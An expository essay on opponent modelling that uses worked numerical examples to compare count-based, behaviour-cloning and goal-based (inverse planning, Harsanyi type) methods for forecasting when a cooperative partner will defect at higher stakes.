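# Predicting Defection from Goals: Inverse Planning and Type Inference in Opponent Modelling

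## Partners who cooperate until it pays to stop

*A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) defines opponent modelling as using prior knowledge and observations to predict the behaviour of agents whose internal states may be partly hidden. The term comes from chess and other competitive games, the setting of much of the early work, but researchers now also use it for negotiators and partners. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it chooses among actions.

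In conditional defection, an agent cooperates until some condition holds and then defects. In the simplest case, the condition is that the gain from defecting is large enough. For example, a supplier might deliver on time for years and then disappear with an unusually large deposit. Until then, the supplier's record looks exactly like that of someone who would never have taken the money.

There is some evidence that people respond to stakes in this way. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) examines the game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants can share a prize or try to take all of it. Contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger, in both absolute and relative terms. The study compares different people who each played once, with no continuing relationship to lose, so it does not show any one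 person switching from cooperation to defection. But it suggests that forecasts of cooperation should depend on the stakes.

### A partner with a clean record

Suppose that a partner in a continuing relationship chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns it 1. Defecting earns it T, the temptation, but ends the relationship, so the partner earns nothing afterwards. The partner discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per round, so a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 to it now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 0.81. Future rounds of cooperation are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 in total, so cooperating in every round is worth 1 + 9 = 10.

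The discount factor and the permanent break after one defection are both standard in game theory. Game theorists often interpret the discount factor as the chance of another round, as in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023). The permanent break resembles the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever.

The partner may be one of two kinds. The opportunist cares only about its own payoff, so it cooperates while T is below 10. The committed partner subtracts 20 from whatever it would earn by defecting. This deduction might represent guilt, a principle or a rule that a designer built in.

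| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting at T = 3 | Value of defecting at T = 15 | Defects when T is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 10 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Committed partner | 10 | −17 | −5 | 30 |

The committed partner would also defect if T were high enough, but its threshold is much higher than the opportunist's. An observer has seen cooperation in all twenty rounds so far, each at T = 3. In an upcoming round at T = 15, the opportunist will defect and the committed partner will not.

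The value of 10 assumes that the partner expects to earn 1 in every later round. An opportunist who saw the large temptation coming would have even more reason to cooperate until then. In the round before it, cooperating and then defecting in the next round is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5, while defecting immediately is worth 3.

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) analyses a game much like this example, called the "envelope game". In each round, one player receives an envelope showing whether the temptation to defect is low or high, and may open it before choosing whether to cooperate. The other player sees whether the first player looked and whether they cooperated, and can then end the relationship. One strategy in the paper is to look and cooperate only when the temptation is low, which is conditional defection.

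Under their condition, a player who looks at the temptation keeps cooperating only if a/(1 − w) ≥ c<sub>h</sub>, where a is the payoff from cooperating, w is the chance of another round and c<sub>h</sub> is the high temptation. With the figures above, the left side is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the right side is 15, so the condition fails. A player who never looks weighs only the average temptation. If temptations of 3 were twenty times as common as temptations of 15, the average would be about 3.6, well below 10. Cooperation without looking would then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, provided that the second player walks away from anyone who looks.

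Hoffman and colleagues also assume that defection hurts the second player so much that having no relationship is better than having a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low. A forecast is most useful under that assumption, since one rare defection can outweigh the gains from all the good rounds. But the second player in the envelope game can see whether the first player looks in the envelope, while the observer here has only twenty acts of cooperation as evidence.

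### Forecasting from past actions

A behaviour-fitted model predicts an agent's actions from patterns in its past actions, without representing what the agent wants. The simplest version counts how often the agent has taken each action. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, give "fictitious play" as the archetype, a 1951 method in which each player models the other this way. If a partner had cooperated in all twenty rounds so far, the method would put the chance of defection at zero, which is too confident.

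Laplace's rule of succession is the classic correction. It assumes that every possible rate of cooperation is equally likely before any rounds are observed. After n acts of cooperation in N rounds, the chance of cooperation in the next round is then (n + 1)/(N + 2). For the partner this is (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 95.5%, which leaves a 4.5% chance of defection. T does not appear in the formula, so the forecast is the same whether T is 3, 15 or 1,500.

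More data of the same kind make the forecast worse. After 200 rounds of cooperation at T = 3, the predicted probability of defection falls to 1/202, or about 0.5%, although the extra rounds provide no evidence about how an opportunist would act at T = 15.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains the rule with balls drawn from an urn and put back, and connects it with "exchangeability", the assumption that the order of the observations, past and future, makes no difference to their probability. That assumption is reasonable for an urn but a poor fit for a partner whose twenty-first round offers five times the temptation of the first twenty. Bertrand Russell (1912) made the same point in *The Problems of Philosophy* with a chicken that expects food from the man who has always fed it,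 until he wrings its neck.

The forecast could depend on T, but the observer has only seen the agent act at T = 3. If the observer keeps a separate count for each level of temptation, the count for T = 15 is empty. The rule of succession then gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), a 50% chance of defection, which is just the rule's starting assumption. Case-based reasoning predicts the action that the agent took in the most similar past situations, so it predicts cooperation. Albrecht and Stone describe a general difficulty with choosing what a count should depend on. Predictions are unreliable if it depends on too little information, and learning is slow if it depends on too much.

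Behavioural cloning trains a model, usually a neural network, to reproduce an agent's action from a description of the situation. A network that takes T as an input can represent a partner who switches at T = 10, at T = 30, or never, and all of these fit twenty rounds at T = 3 equally well. The data don't constrain the network's output at T = 15, so that output depends on the network's design and training procedure.

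Some networks also compress an opponent's history into a summary, often called an embedding, and use it to adapt their predictions to that opponent. This helps when opponents have different histories, but here the opportunist and the committed partner have the same history, so the network gives them the same embedding. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes behavioural cloning as data-hungry and brittle, and cites earlier work in which networks that learn such representations of agents were still brittle.

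Jha and colleagues' own method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short computer programs that could have produced the observed actions, then weights the programs by how well they fit. It avoids reasoning about beliefs and desires, so it too counts as behaviour-fitted. Applied to the partner, it might well produce the programs "cooperate" and "cooperate unless T exceeds 10", which both fit all twenty rounds. Jha and colleagues prefer concise programs because shorter explanations tend to generalise better, but if the partner is an opportunist, that preference would favour the wrong program.

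Two kinds of data would close the gap. One is observations of this partner at temptations above 10, though the first such observation may be the defection the observer hoped to foresee. The other is records of many other partners who behaved well at low temptations and later met high ones. If 30 out of 100 such partners had defected at around T = 15, a network trained on those records could forecast about a 30% chance of defection for a new partner with a clean record, without modelling goals. This works only if other partners have already faced the large temptations and the new partner resembles them. Where such records exist, the case for modelling goals is much weaker.

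### Forecasting from goals

A goal-based model predicts an agent's actions by calculating which ones would serve the agent's supposed goals, given the agent's beliefs. This calculation includes the temptation payoff, T. An observer who supposes the partner is an opportunist therefore compares 15 with 10 and expects defection, even without having seen a round at T = 15.

An experiment on infants shows the difference in a simpler setting. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe it in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues showed infants a coloured circle "jumping" in a curve over an obstacle to reach another object. They then moved the obstacle out of the way. In some displays the circle repeated its old curve, and in others it went straight to the object. Infants looked longer at the old curve, and developmental psychologists take longer looking as a sign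 of surprise. A second group, who had first watched the same curved path with no obstacle to explain it, looked equally long at both displays.

A model fitted to the circle's past movements would have predicted the curved path. The infants in the first group seem to have inferred that the circle's goal was to reach the object efficiently, and worked out what that required once the obstacle was gone. A rise in T from 3 to 15 similarly changes the best way to pursue a goal without changing the goal itself.

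The observer cannot see the partner's goal, so it has to consider several candidates. Game theorists call each candidate a type, which covers everything private to an agent that shapes its choices, above all its payoffs and beliefs. The opportunist and the committed partner are two types. The definition includes beliefs because they can change the forecast as much as payoffs can. A purely self-interested partner who puts the chance of another round at 0.95 instead of 0.9 values cooperation at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so it would cooperate at T = 15.

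Before the partner acts, the observer gives each type a probability, the prior. The probability that the observer gives it after seeing the partner act is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(type | actions) = P(actions | type) × P(type) / P(actions)

A type gains probability when the observed actions were more likely under it than under the other types. To forecast the next action, the observer weights each type's prediction by that type's posterior probability. Let q be the posterior probability that the partner is an opportunist. Leaving mistakes aside, an opportunist is certain to defect at T = 15 and a committed partner is certain not to, so the chance of defection is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. At T = 3 the chance is zero. The goal-based forecast for T = 15 is therefore higher than the 4.5% from counting whenever q is more than 1 in 22.

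### Three lines of research

The idea of a type comes from the theory of Bayesian games, in which players are uncertain about one another's private characteristics. Albrecht and Stone trace this work to John Harsanyi's 1967 paper. The central questions in this work were whether players learn to predict each other through repeated play and whether their play settles into an equilibrium. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players' predictions come arbitrarily close to the true course of play if their beliefs give some probability to every event that can happen.

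Artificial intelligence researchers later borrowed the word "type" and used it more loosely. In much of their work, a type is any complete rule for choosing actions, even a black box with no explanation in terms of payoffs. This looser definition is convenient, but a list of black boxes includes a partner who switches to defection at T = 10 only if someone thought to add one. If types are defined by payoffs, researchers can calculate the switching point instead.

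Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Ng and Russell gave early algorithms for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward function, rather than the policy (the rule linking situations to actions), is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

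Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reward function should transfer better than a learned policy because even a slight change in the environment can make the policy useless, while the reward function usually still applies. They list uses in prediction such as forecasting the routes of taxi drivers and the movements of guards on patrol. They also stress that many different rewards explain the same behaviour, a difficulty Ng and Russell had noticed at the start. For example, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since an agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to prefer one over another.

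In cognitive science the corresponding idea is inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have made its actions sensible plans. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle of rationality, the expectation that agents will choose actions that achieve their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged the figures' goals. In the third, they predicted future actions, the task closest to forecasting a defection. Baker and colleagues found that inverse planning models could closely match human judgements in these very simple displays.

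Their 2009 models assumed that the agent knew its surroundings fully. Later work infers beliefs together with goals. This approach, often called Bayesian theory of mind, is still used. For example, *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines Bayesian inverse planning as inferring both from observed behaviour.

All these methods use a model of how an agent's wants produce its actions to infer the wants from the actions. They differ in how much the agent knows about being observed. A player in a Bayesian game may realise that the other player is drawing conclusions from its moves, and may choose them accordingly. The figures in the mazes do not, and Albrecht and Stone note that most plan recognition methods assume the agent is unaware of its observer. An opportunist who wants to keep a profitable relationship going has good reason to be aware that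 its partner is observing it.

### What remains to be settled

Goal-based models can foresee the defection in the example because every payoff is known and the partner calculates without error. But real agents plan imperfectly, and an observer has to estimate what they stand to gain.

Jha and colleagues point out that inverse planning relies on priors and lists of hypotheses that people have to supply, and that it requires heavy computation at the moment of prediction. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the inference needs strong prior knowledge of what agents may want. Albrecht and Stone warn that reasoning over types can give wrong predictions when the true type is missing from the list, and that the probabilities on the remaining types cannot reveal the omission. An observer who had never considered that a partner might be an opportunist would become very sure that the partner was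 committed.

Goal-based models can also fail when good behaviour hides a partner's goals. Both types cooperate at T = 3, so the twenty rounds that led to the counting rule's error give a goal-based model very little evidence for telling the types apart. If the record cannot change q, the forecast for T = 15 depends on the value the observer assumed at the outset. The forecast would still respond to the size of the temptation, but the observer would have to get q from something other than the partner's behaviour.

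## Stating what the other agent may want and what it stands to gain

Before seeing any behaviour, an observer who wants to forecast an agent's actions from its goals must specify the agent's options, its payoff for each outcome, how far ahead it looks and what it believes. Together these describe one type. The observer must also list the types the agent might be and assign each a probability.

Many of these inputs are guesses, and some wrong guesses do more damage than others. Changing one assumption about the opportunist at a time moves the temptation at which it defects:

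| Changed assumption | Defects when T is above | At T = 3 | At T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Cooperates | Defects |
| It can find a new partner after defecting and earn 0.5 a round | 5.5 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Cooperation pays 2 a round | 20 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Its discount factor is 0.5 | 2 | Defects | Defects |
| It sees a two-thirds chance that nobody will notice a defection | 4 | Cooperates | Defects |

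### Describing one type

The example gives the partner two options and assumes that it gets nothing after defecting. A real partner may also be able to start again with someone who has not heard about the defection. If the new relationship yielded half as much as the old one, it would be worth 4.5 to the partner, and the threshold would fall from 10 to 5.5. An observer who overlooked this option would still correctly predict defection at T = 15, but would wrongly expect cooperation at T = 8. A mistake about the threshold makes a forecast wrong only when the temptation lies between the assumed threshold and the true one.

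Payoffs are harder to determine because they include more than money. The committed partner's inner cost of 20 is only an estimate. If the true figure were 4, its threshold would be 14, so it would cooperate at T = 3 and defect at T = 15, just like the opportunist. The value a partner places on monetary payoffs can also be misjudged. Harsanyi (1967) notes in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that players can usually assume that others prefer more money to less, but may not know how much risk they would take to get it. If the discount factor of 0.9 is the chance of another round, cooperating is a gamble on the relationship continuing. A partner who dislikes gambles would accept a guaranteed payoff somewhat below 10 instead.

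Misjudging how far ahead the partner looks can do the most harm. With a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so an opportunist would defect at T = 3. An observer who wrongly assumed 0.5 would conclude from twenty rounds of cooperation at T = 3 that the partner could not be an opportunist, and would trust it at T = 15. But an opportunist with a discount factor between 2/3 and 14/15 (about 0.67 and 0.93) would cooperate at T = 3 and defect at T = 15, so those twenty rounds would not distinguish it from a committed partner.

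Whether the partner defects depends partly on its beliefs. If it learned that the relationship would end after the current round whatever it did, cooperating would be worth only 1, and an opportunist would defect at T = 3. If it thinks a defection will go unnoticed with probability u, defecting is worth T + 9u, because it keeps the future rounds, worth 9, with that probability. The threshold for defecting becomes 10 − 9u, which is 4 when u is two-thirds. The observer's intention to leave deters the partner only if the partner believes it, so the same calculation applies when the partner thinks the observer will notice but might forgive, with u as the chance of forgiveness. If it is sure of forgiveness, any T above 1 is enough for it to defect.

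The modeller also has to allow for choice noise, the chance that an agent takes an option other than its best one. Otherwise, a single mistake by the agent would permanently rule out its true type.

### Harsanyi's types

Beliefs about beliefs create a further difficulty. The partner's choice depends on whether it expects forgiveness. The observer's choice depends on what it thinks the partner expects, the partner may take that into account as well, and so on. Harsanyi thought this infinite regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

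He solved this problem in a three-part paper, published in 1967 and 1968, by replacing the original game with one in which chance moves first. A lottery gives each player a type, which includes the player's beliefs about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but everyone knows the lottery's probabilities. A player can therefore use those probabilities and its own type to work out what the others probably believe, without building up layers of expectations one at a time.

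In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and each is unsure of the other's costs and finances. Before they choose their prices, two chance events determine the firms' costs and resources, and two more determine how much each firm learns about its rival. This lets each firm assign a probability to how much its rival knows, just as it does to its rival's costs.

For the partner in the example, the lottery might determine whether it is an opportunist and whether it expects forgiveness, which gives four types. An opportunist who expects forgiveness would have defected in the first round, so, barring mistakes, the record rules out this type. The other three would all have cooperated at T = 3. Of these, only the opportunist who does not expect forgiveness would defect at T = 15.

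Harsanyi also showed that uncertainty about what an agent can do can be treated as uncertainty about its payoffs. The modeller can treat an unavailable move as available but with a payoff so low that the agent never chooses it. For forecasting, a partner who physically cannot take the deposit is then the same type as one who would feel too guilty to take it.

The shared lottery is the most demanding part of the construction. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) write in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that the idea was controversial at the time because it assumed that players know the true distribution of types from the start. But an observer who only wants to forecast one partner can do without it. The observer needs its own probabilities for what the partner wants and believes, and the partner need not agree with them. A shared lottery matters when an analyst wants to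 solve for both sides' strategies at once.

### Types as payoffs and types as policies

Albrecht and colleagues use types differently in Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). Each type is a black-box program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each action. HBA starts with a list of these programs and raises the probability of those that predict the other agent's actions well. It then builds a tree of possible futures, weights the branches by the types' probabilities and predicted actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff for itself. The formal definition also gives every type a payoff function, but HBA never uses the other agent's payoffs to predict that agent's actions.

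Suppose an observer's list of programs contains "always cooperate", "cooperate nineteen times out of twenty" and "copy the observer's last move". Each program returns a prediction for T = 15, since it covers every possible history. But none refers to T, so all three predict much the same behaviour at T = 15 as at T = 3. To foresee the defection, the observer would need a fourth program, "cooperate unless T exceeds 10".

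A payoff type's threshold comes from a calculation, so it changes when circumstances do. If a new contract doubled the value of cooperation to 2 a round, the opportunist's threshold would rise to 20. The observer could then expect cooperation at T = 15, while a policy written under the old contract would still predict defection.

Policy types can describe habits, learning rules and errors that make little sense as the pursuit of any goal. Albrecht and colleagues point out that it is hard to justify assuming that unfamiliar agents are perfectly rational, and that people often are not. Policy types can also save the observer from solving the other agent's planning problem. A partner who cooperates out of habit and never considers T is easier to describe as a policy. An observer can also include both kinds of type on the same list.

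*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) covers the field in which agents learn to work with unfamiliar teammates without coordinating beforehand. It describes three ways to make a list of types: experts write it, researchers extract it from data, or reinforcement learning generates a varied population. One research group took its types from work that many students submitted for an assignment. Such lists can be very varied, but the field assumes that all teammates share an objective and that any private aims do not conflict with it. A list built for this purpose is therefore unlikely to include a partner who defects when it stands to gain enough.

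### What the convergence results guarantee

If the list of types is good, experience will, under certain conditions, eventually correct the predictions, though not necessarily the probabilities assigned to the types. This follows from a theorem in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Albrecht and colleagues extended the result to HBA, assuming that the other agent keeps one type throughout, that this type is on the list and that every type on the list starts with a probability above zero. Then for any percentage error, however small, there is a round after which the predicted probability of every possible future course of play stays within that percentage of its true probability.

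An observer can predict an agent's moves correctly without knowing its type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two types that both cooperate as long as the other player does. After a defection, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Either type could have made the switch, and both behave identically afterwards, so an observer who sees it predicts every later move correctly but never becomes certain which type it faces.

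The same gap limits the theorem's use here. If T stayed at 3 forever, an observer with both types on its list would predict every round correctly without learning anything about which type it faced. If T rises to 15 in round 21, the theorem does not bound the error in that round's forecast, because it guarantees accuracy only from some unspecified round onwards. After a defection the observer would know the type, but the relationship in which it could use that knowledge would be over.

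The guarantee can also fail if an agent changes type, as a supplier might under new management. The usual calculation multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to each observed action. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the agent switches between them. Once both actions have appeared, both types have a probability of zero and the method breaks down. Albrecht and colleagues therefore also consider adding the probabilities. This handles switching but can go wrong when an agent is consistent. If the agent always plays A, and the possible types are "always A" and "A half the time", adding gives them probabilities of two-thirds and one-third instead of one and zero. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if, in the long run, the types almost never choose the same action and almost never randomise. The opportunist and the committed partner did not meet the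 first of these conditions over the twenty rounds, because they chose the same action in every round.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996) doubt that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result is relevant in practice. The result depends on absolute continuity, which here means that the players agree from the outset on which events are possible. Miller and Sanchirico give another proof of convergence that makes the role of this condition clearer. Their objection seems especially strong for conditional defection, where the hard part is often considering the possibility at all.

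### When the true type is missing

Albrecht and colleagues also study lists that leave out the true type. In one example, an agent alternates between two actions, left and right, while the list contains only "always right" and "left, right, right" repeated. Each listed type predicts the agent's action correctly about half the time. The other player has to match the agent's action once. Despite the faulty list, the player always succeeds by the second round, when both types correctly predict "right".

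If the only type on the list is "right, left, right, left", however, the player chooses the opposite action to the agent in every round and never completes the task. It keeps expecting to succeed because it has no other type to consider. Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap a player in a cycle of actions that should succeed according to the list but cannot.

They suggest, as one remedy, including a method that learns the agent's behaviour from scratch, so that probability can shift towards it when the ready-made types fail. They also developed a statistical test that checks, during the interaction, whether a supposed type fits the agent's behaviour. Both could help the player who keeps choosing the wrong side. But an observer who has listed only the committed partner gets no warning from the twenty rounds, because the committed type predicted all of them correctly.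 A learning method trained on those rounds would predict more cooperation.

### How much the prior matters

Researchers often give every type the same prior probability, partly because a few observations can change the probabilities so much that the prior may seem unimportant. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested whether the prior matters in 78 repeated two-player, two-action games. The players had the same favourite outcome in 21 of the games and different ones in the other 57.

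HBA controlled one player. In each play it received a list containing the other player's true type and nine randomly generated types. The researchers generated types as agents that try to lead or follow the other player towards a particular pattern of play, as decision trees, or as small neural networks. They ran each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent. One was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The other two learned from HBA's past actions and played for 10,000 rounds, but only in the 48 games where the opponent had no action that was best whatever HBA did.

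"An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types" compared ten priors. One was uniform, and another gave a random half of the types almost no probability. Four scored each type by the payoff it would bring to HBA, the payoff it would bring to the other player, or the sum or product of the two. These priors raised the scores to the tenth power, so a type with a 10% higher score started with about 2.6 times the probability. The last four chose probabilities to limit the expected loss from planning against the wrong type.

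HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty, but the prior still significantly affected long-term payoffs. Different priors led HBA to open differently, and the other player adapted to those opening moves, so the two could settle into different patterns of play. Planning further ahead could reduce or increase this effect. HBA consistently earned more with the prior that favoured types profitable to it than with the uniform prior, while the random prior had no consistent effect.

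This finding concerns which assumptions raise payoffs, and an assumption can do that without being accurate. Albrecht and colleagues compare the effect to optimism, since HBA had no evidence that the types offering it higher payoffs were more common. When HBA's assumption was wrong, new observations soon corrected it. An observer who gave more weight to the committed type because committed partners are pleasant to deal with would not discover the mistake until T rose. The true type was also always among those HBA considered in these experiments, and it usually became clear quickly, whereas an observer who starts with a 10% chance that the partner is an opportunist still has that 10% after twenty rounds.

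### Simulating an adversary with unknown goals

Two or three fixed types describe uncertainty about discount factors and inner costs only crudely. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) developed adversarial risk analysis, in which an analyst puts probability distributions on an adversary's utilities and beliefs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain the usual calculation in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. The analyst draws a set of utilities and beliefs from these distributions, works out the adversary's best action for that set, and repeats this many times. An action's predicted probability is the share of draws in which it is the best one.

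Suppose the observer is unsure how patient an opportunist would be, and considers every discount factor from 0.85 to 0.95 equally likely. Cooperating is then worth between 6.7 and 20. Of 1,000 simulated opportunists, about 833 would defect at T = 15 because their discount factors are below 14/15. With a single estimate of 0.9, the forecast probability that an opportunist defects jumps from 0% to 100% as T passes 10. With the range, it is 0% up to T = 6.7, then rises to 50% at T = 10 and 100% at T = 20. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that decisions reached this way tend to be more robust than standard game-theoretic ones, which rely on single estimates of the adversary's judgements.

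The analyst can also allow for an adversary who is not maximising anything. Banks and colleagues describe an analyst who gives a one-third chance to each of three types of opponent: one who plays an equilibrium strategy, one who does not think strategically, and one who responds to a simple model of the analyst. To forecast the non-strategic opponent, they count past actions and add a starting value to the count for each action. If the starting values are 1, this is Laplace's rule, so the 4.5% forecast from counting can be one part of a larger forecast that covers all three types.

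*Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the approach to threats from insiders, who resemble the partner in the example because the organisation already trusts them. The defender typically does not know an insider's utilities and probabilities, so it treats these as random.

All this takes considerable work. To predict an adversary who thinks about her choice, the analyst needs distributions for his utilities, the probabilities he assigns to different outcomes, and what he expects her to do. If he also models her reasoning, she needs distributions for what he thinks her utilities and beliefs are. Banks and colleagues advise her to stop adding levels when she has no more information, and to use a deliberately uninformative distribution at that level. They add that people rarely reason beyond two such levels outside highly structured games such as chess.

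Adversarial risk analysis can also supply the types and prior that Harsanyi's construction leaves open. Each simulated set of utilities and beliefs corresponds to a type, and the distribution from which the analyst draws them corresponds to the prior. Banks and colleagues show that the two approaches recommend the same decision if the adversary moves after seeing the defender's choice. When both sides move at once, the recommendations can differ.

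### Where the probabilities can come from

Known incentives are usually the best place to start. A contract, a price list or a penalty clause shows roughly what a partner would gain or lose, and sometimes this is enough. Banks and colleagues prove that an adversary will not choose an action if, whatever the analyst does, the most it could be worth to the adversary is less than the least that some other action could be worth. If every plausible discount factor makes cooperation worth at least 6.7, an opportunist will not defect at T = 3, even if the observer is unsure how patient it is. Knowing the incentives helps much less in estimating q, since both types are offered the same 15.

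A base rate can fill that gap. Harsanyi suggested thinking of the players as drawn at random from populations containing a mixture of types, which makes q the share of opportunists in the population. If 30 of 100 comparable partners had defected at T = 15, the observer could set q at 30%. The observer can then use the two types to forecast defection at temptations nobody has recorded. At T = 40 both types would defect, so the forecast would be 100%. Deciding which partners are comparable is difficult. A firm that starts paying unusually large deposits, for example, may attract more opportunists than it met before.

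Expert judgement is often the only source of estimates for a new situation. Banks and colleagues report that breaking the question into parts has advantages over asking experts directly for the probability of an adversary's action. An expert on suppliers may have little idea whether a particular supplier would disappear with a deposit, but a good idea of how much it earns from repeat orders and how easily it could find other customers.

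Without any of these, modellers usually choose a uniform prior, which Mirsky and colleagues describe as common in ad hoc teamwork. Its probabilities depend on how the modeller divides up the list of types, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the list has one opportunistic type and one committed type, the chance of an opportunist is 50%. If the modeller splits commitment into guilt, principle and a built-in rule, that chance falls to 25%, although nothing about the partner has changed.

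Language models can help with the list. Jha and colleagues' ROTE already uses one to write candidate programs, which are policy types. A language model could also propose goals and circumstances, for example that a supplier is close to bankruptcy and no longer cares about future orders. The probability of such a motive still has to come from incentives, records or experts, because describing a motive does not show how common it is. But the suggestion may be worth checking, because a supplier whose troubles began after the twentieth round would have the same clean record as the committed partner. A supplier that had been close to bankruptcy all along would probably have defected at T = 3.

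## Inferring goals from observed actions

An observer who has a list of types and a prior can use inverse planning to turn an agent's past actions into a forecast. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each type, plan as that type would, and work out what each available action is worth to it.
2. Turn those values into the probability that the type would take each action.
3. Multiply the type's prior by its probability for every action the agent actually took.
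4. Divide each result by the total for all types. This gives the posterior.
5. In a new situation, plan again for each type, turn the new values into probabilities, and average them, weighting each type by its posterior.

Step 2 needs an assumption about mistakes. Most researchers use the softmax rule, which makes an action more likely the more it is worth:

P(action | type) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

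The noise parameter, β, sets how reliably the agent picks its best option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses the best option. With two options, the chance of taking the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in their values. For any positive β, the chance of a mistake therefore falls quickly as the gap grows.

### The forecast after twenty rounds

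Suppose the observer assigns the opportunist type a prior of 0.2, perhaps from records of similar partners, and sets β to 1. At T = 3, cooperating is worth 10 to the opportunist and defecting is worth 3. The gap is 7, so the opportunist cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−7)) = 0.99909. For the committed partner the gap is 27, so the chance that it defects by mistake is about 2 in a trillion.

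| | Opportunist | Committed partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of cooperating once at T = 3 | 0.99909 | Almost 1 |
| Chance of cooperating in all twenty rounds | 0.982 | Almost 1 |
| Prior × chance of the record | 0.196 | 0.800 |
| Posterior | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| Chance of defecting at T = 15 | 0.993 | Almost 0 |
| Posterior × chance of defecting | 0.196 | Almost 0 |

The twenty rounds multiply the odds of the opportunist type by 0.982, which lowers its probability from 0.2 to 0.197. At T = 15, the opportunist values defecting 5 more than cooperating and defects with probability 0.993. The forecast chance of defection is therefore 19.6%, compared with 4.5% from the rule of succession.

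The warning came almost entirely from the prior and the planner. The prior set a one-in-five chance of an opportunist, and the planner computed what an opportunist would do at T = 15. Before the first round, the same calculation would have given 0.2 × 0.993 = 19.9%, so twenty rounds of observation changed the forecast by only 0.3 percentage points. More rounds at T = 3 would add little, since both types cooperate there. With a prior of 0.05, the forecast would have been 4.9%, barely higher than the one from counting.

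A defection at T = 3 would have been much more informative. It is very unlikely under either type, but about 485 million times more likely under the opportunist. The observer should still be wary of this ratio, because an accident, or an impatient type of partner the observer had not considered, might explain the defection better than either type does.

### Choosing the noise parameter

The example's evidence is weak partly because β = 1 makes mistakes rare. Other values change both the posterior and the forecast:

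| β | Opportunist's chance of cooperating at T = 3 | Posterior for the opportunist | Forecast of defection at T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 1 | 0.200 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 0.99909 | 0.197 | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.121 | 11.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.0003 | 18.3% |

At β = 0.5, an opportunist would slip about once in 34 rounds, so twenty rounds without a slip are moderate evidence of commitment, and the forecast falls to 11.2%. At β = 0.1, an opportunist would defect in a third of all rounds, so the same record almost rules out an opportunist. The forecast is still 18.3%, because with that much noise even a committed partner has an 18% chance of defecting by mistake at T = 15. The forecasts for β = 1 and β = 0.1 therefore rest on opposite conclusions about the partner, which an observer couldn't tell from the forecasts alone.

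The value of β also depends on the units used to measure payoffs. Halving the unit doubles every gap between payoffs, which has the same effect as doubling β. An estimate from one setting therefore can't simply be carried over to another.

### Mazes and reward functions

Baker and colleagues used this procedure to model how people interpret an agent's movements. Their mazes were grids of 17 by 9 squares, and the agent incurred a small penalty for each step until it reached its goal. In the first experiment, sixteen people watched part of an agent's path and rated how likely each of three marked objects was to be its goal.

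In some mazes, the shortest routes to objects A and B both went around a solid wall. People who saw the agent go around were unsure which object it wanted. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shorter route to B. When the agent ignored the gap and went around, people thought B was a much less likely goal, as the inverse planning model predicted. The same path helped people tell the goals apart only when an agent with one of those goals would have taken a different path. Cooperation at T = 3 is like going around the solid wall: it is the best choice for both types, so it doesn't distinguish them.

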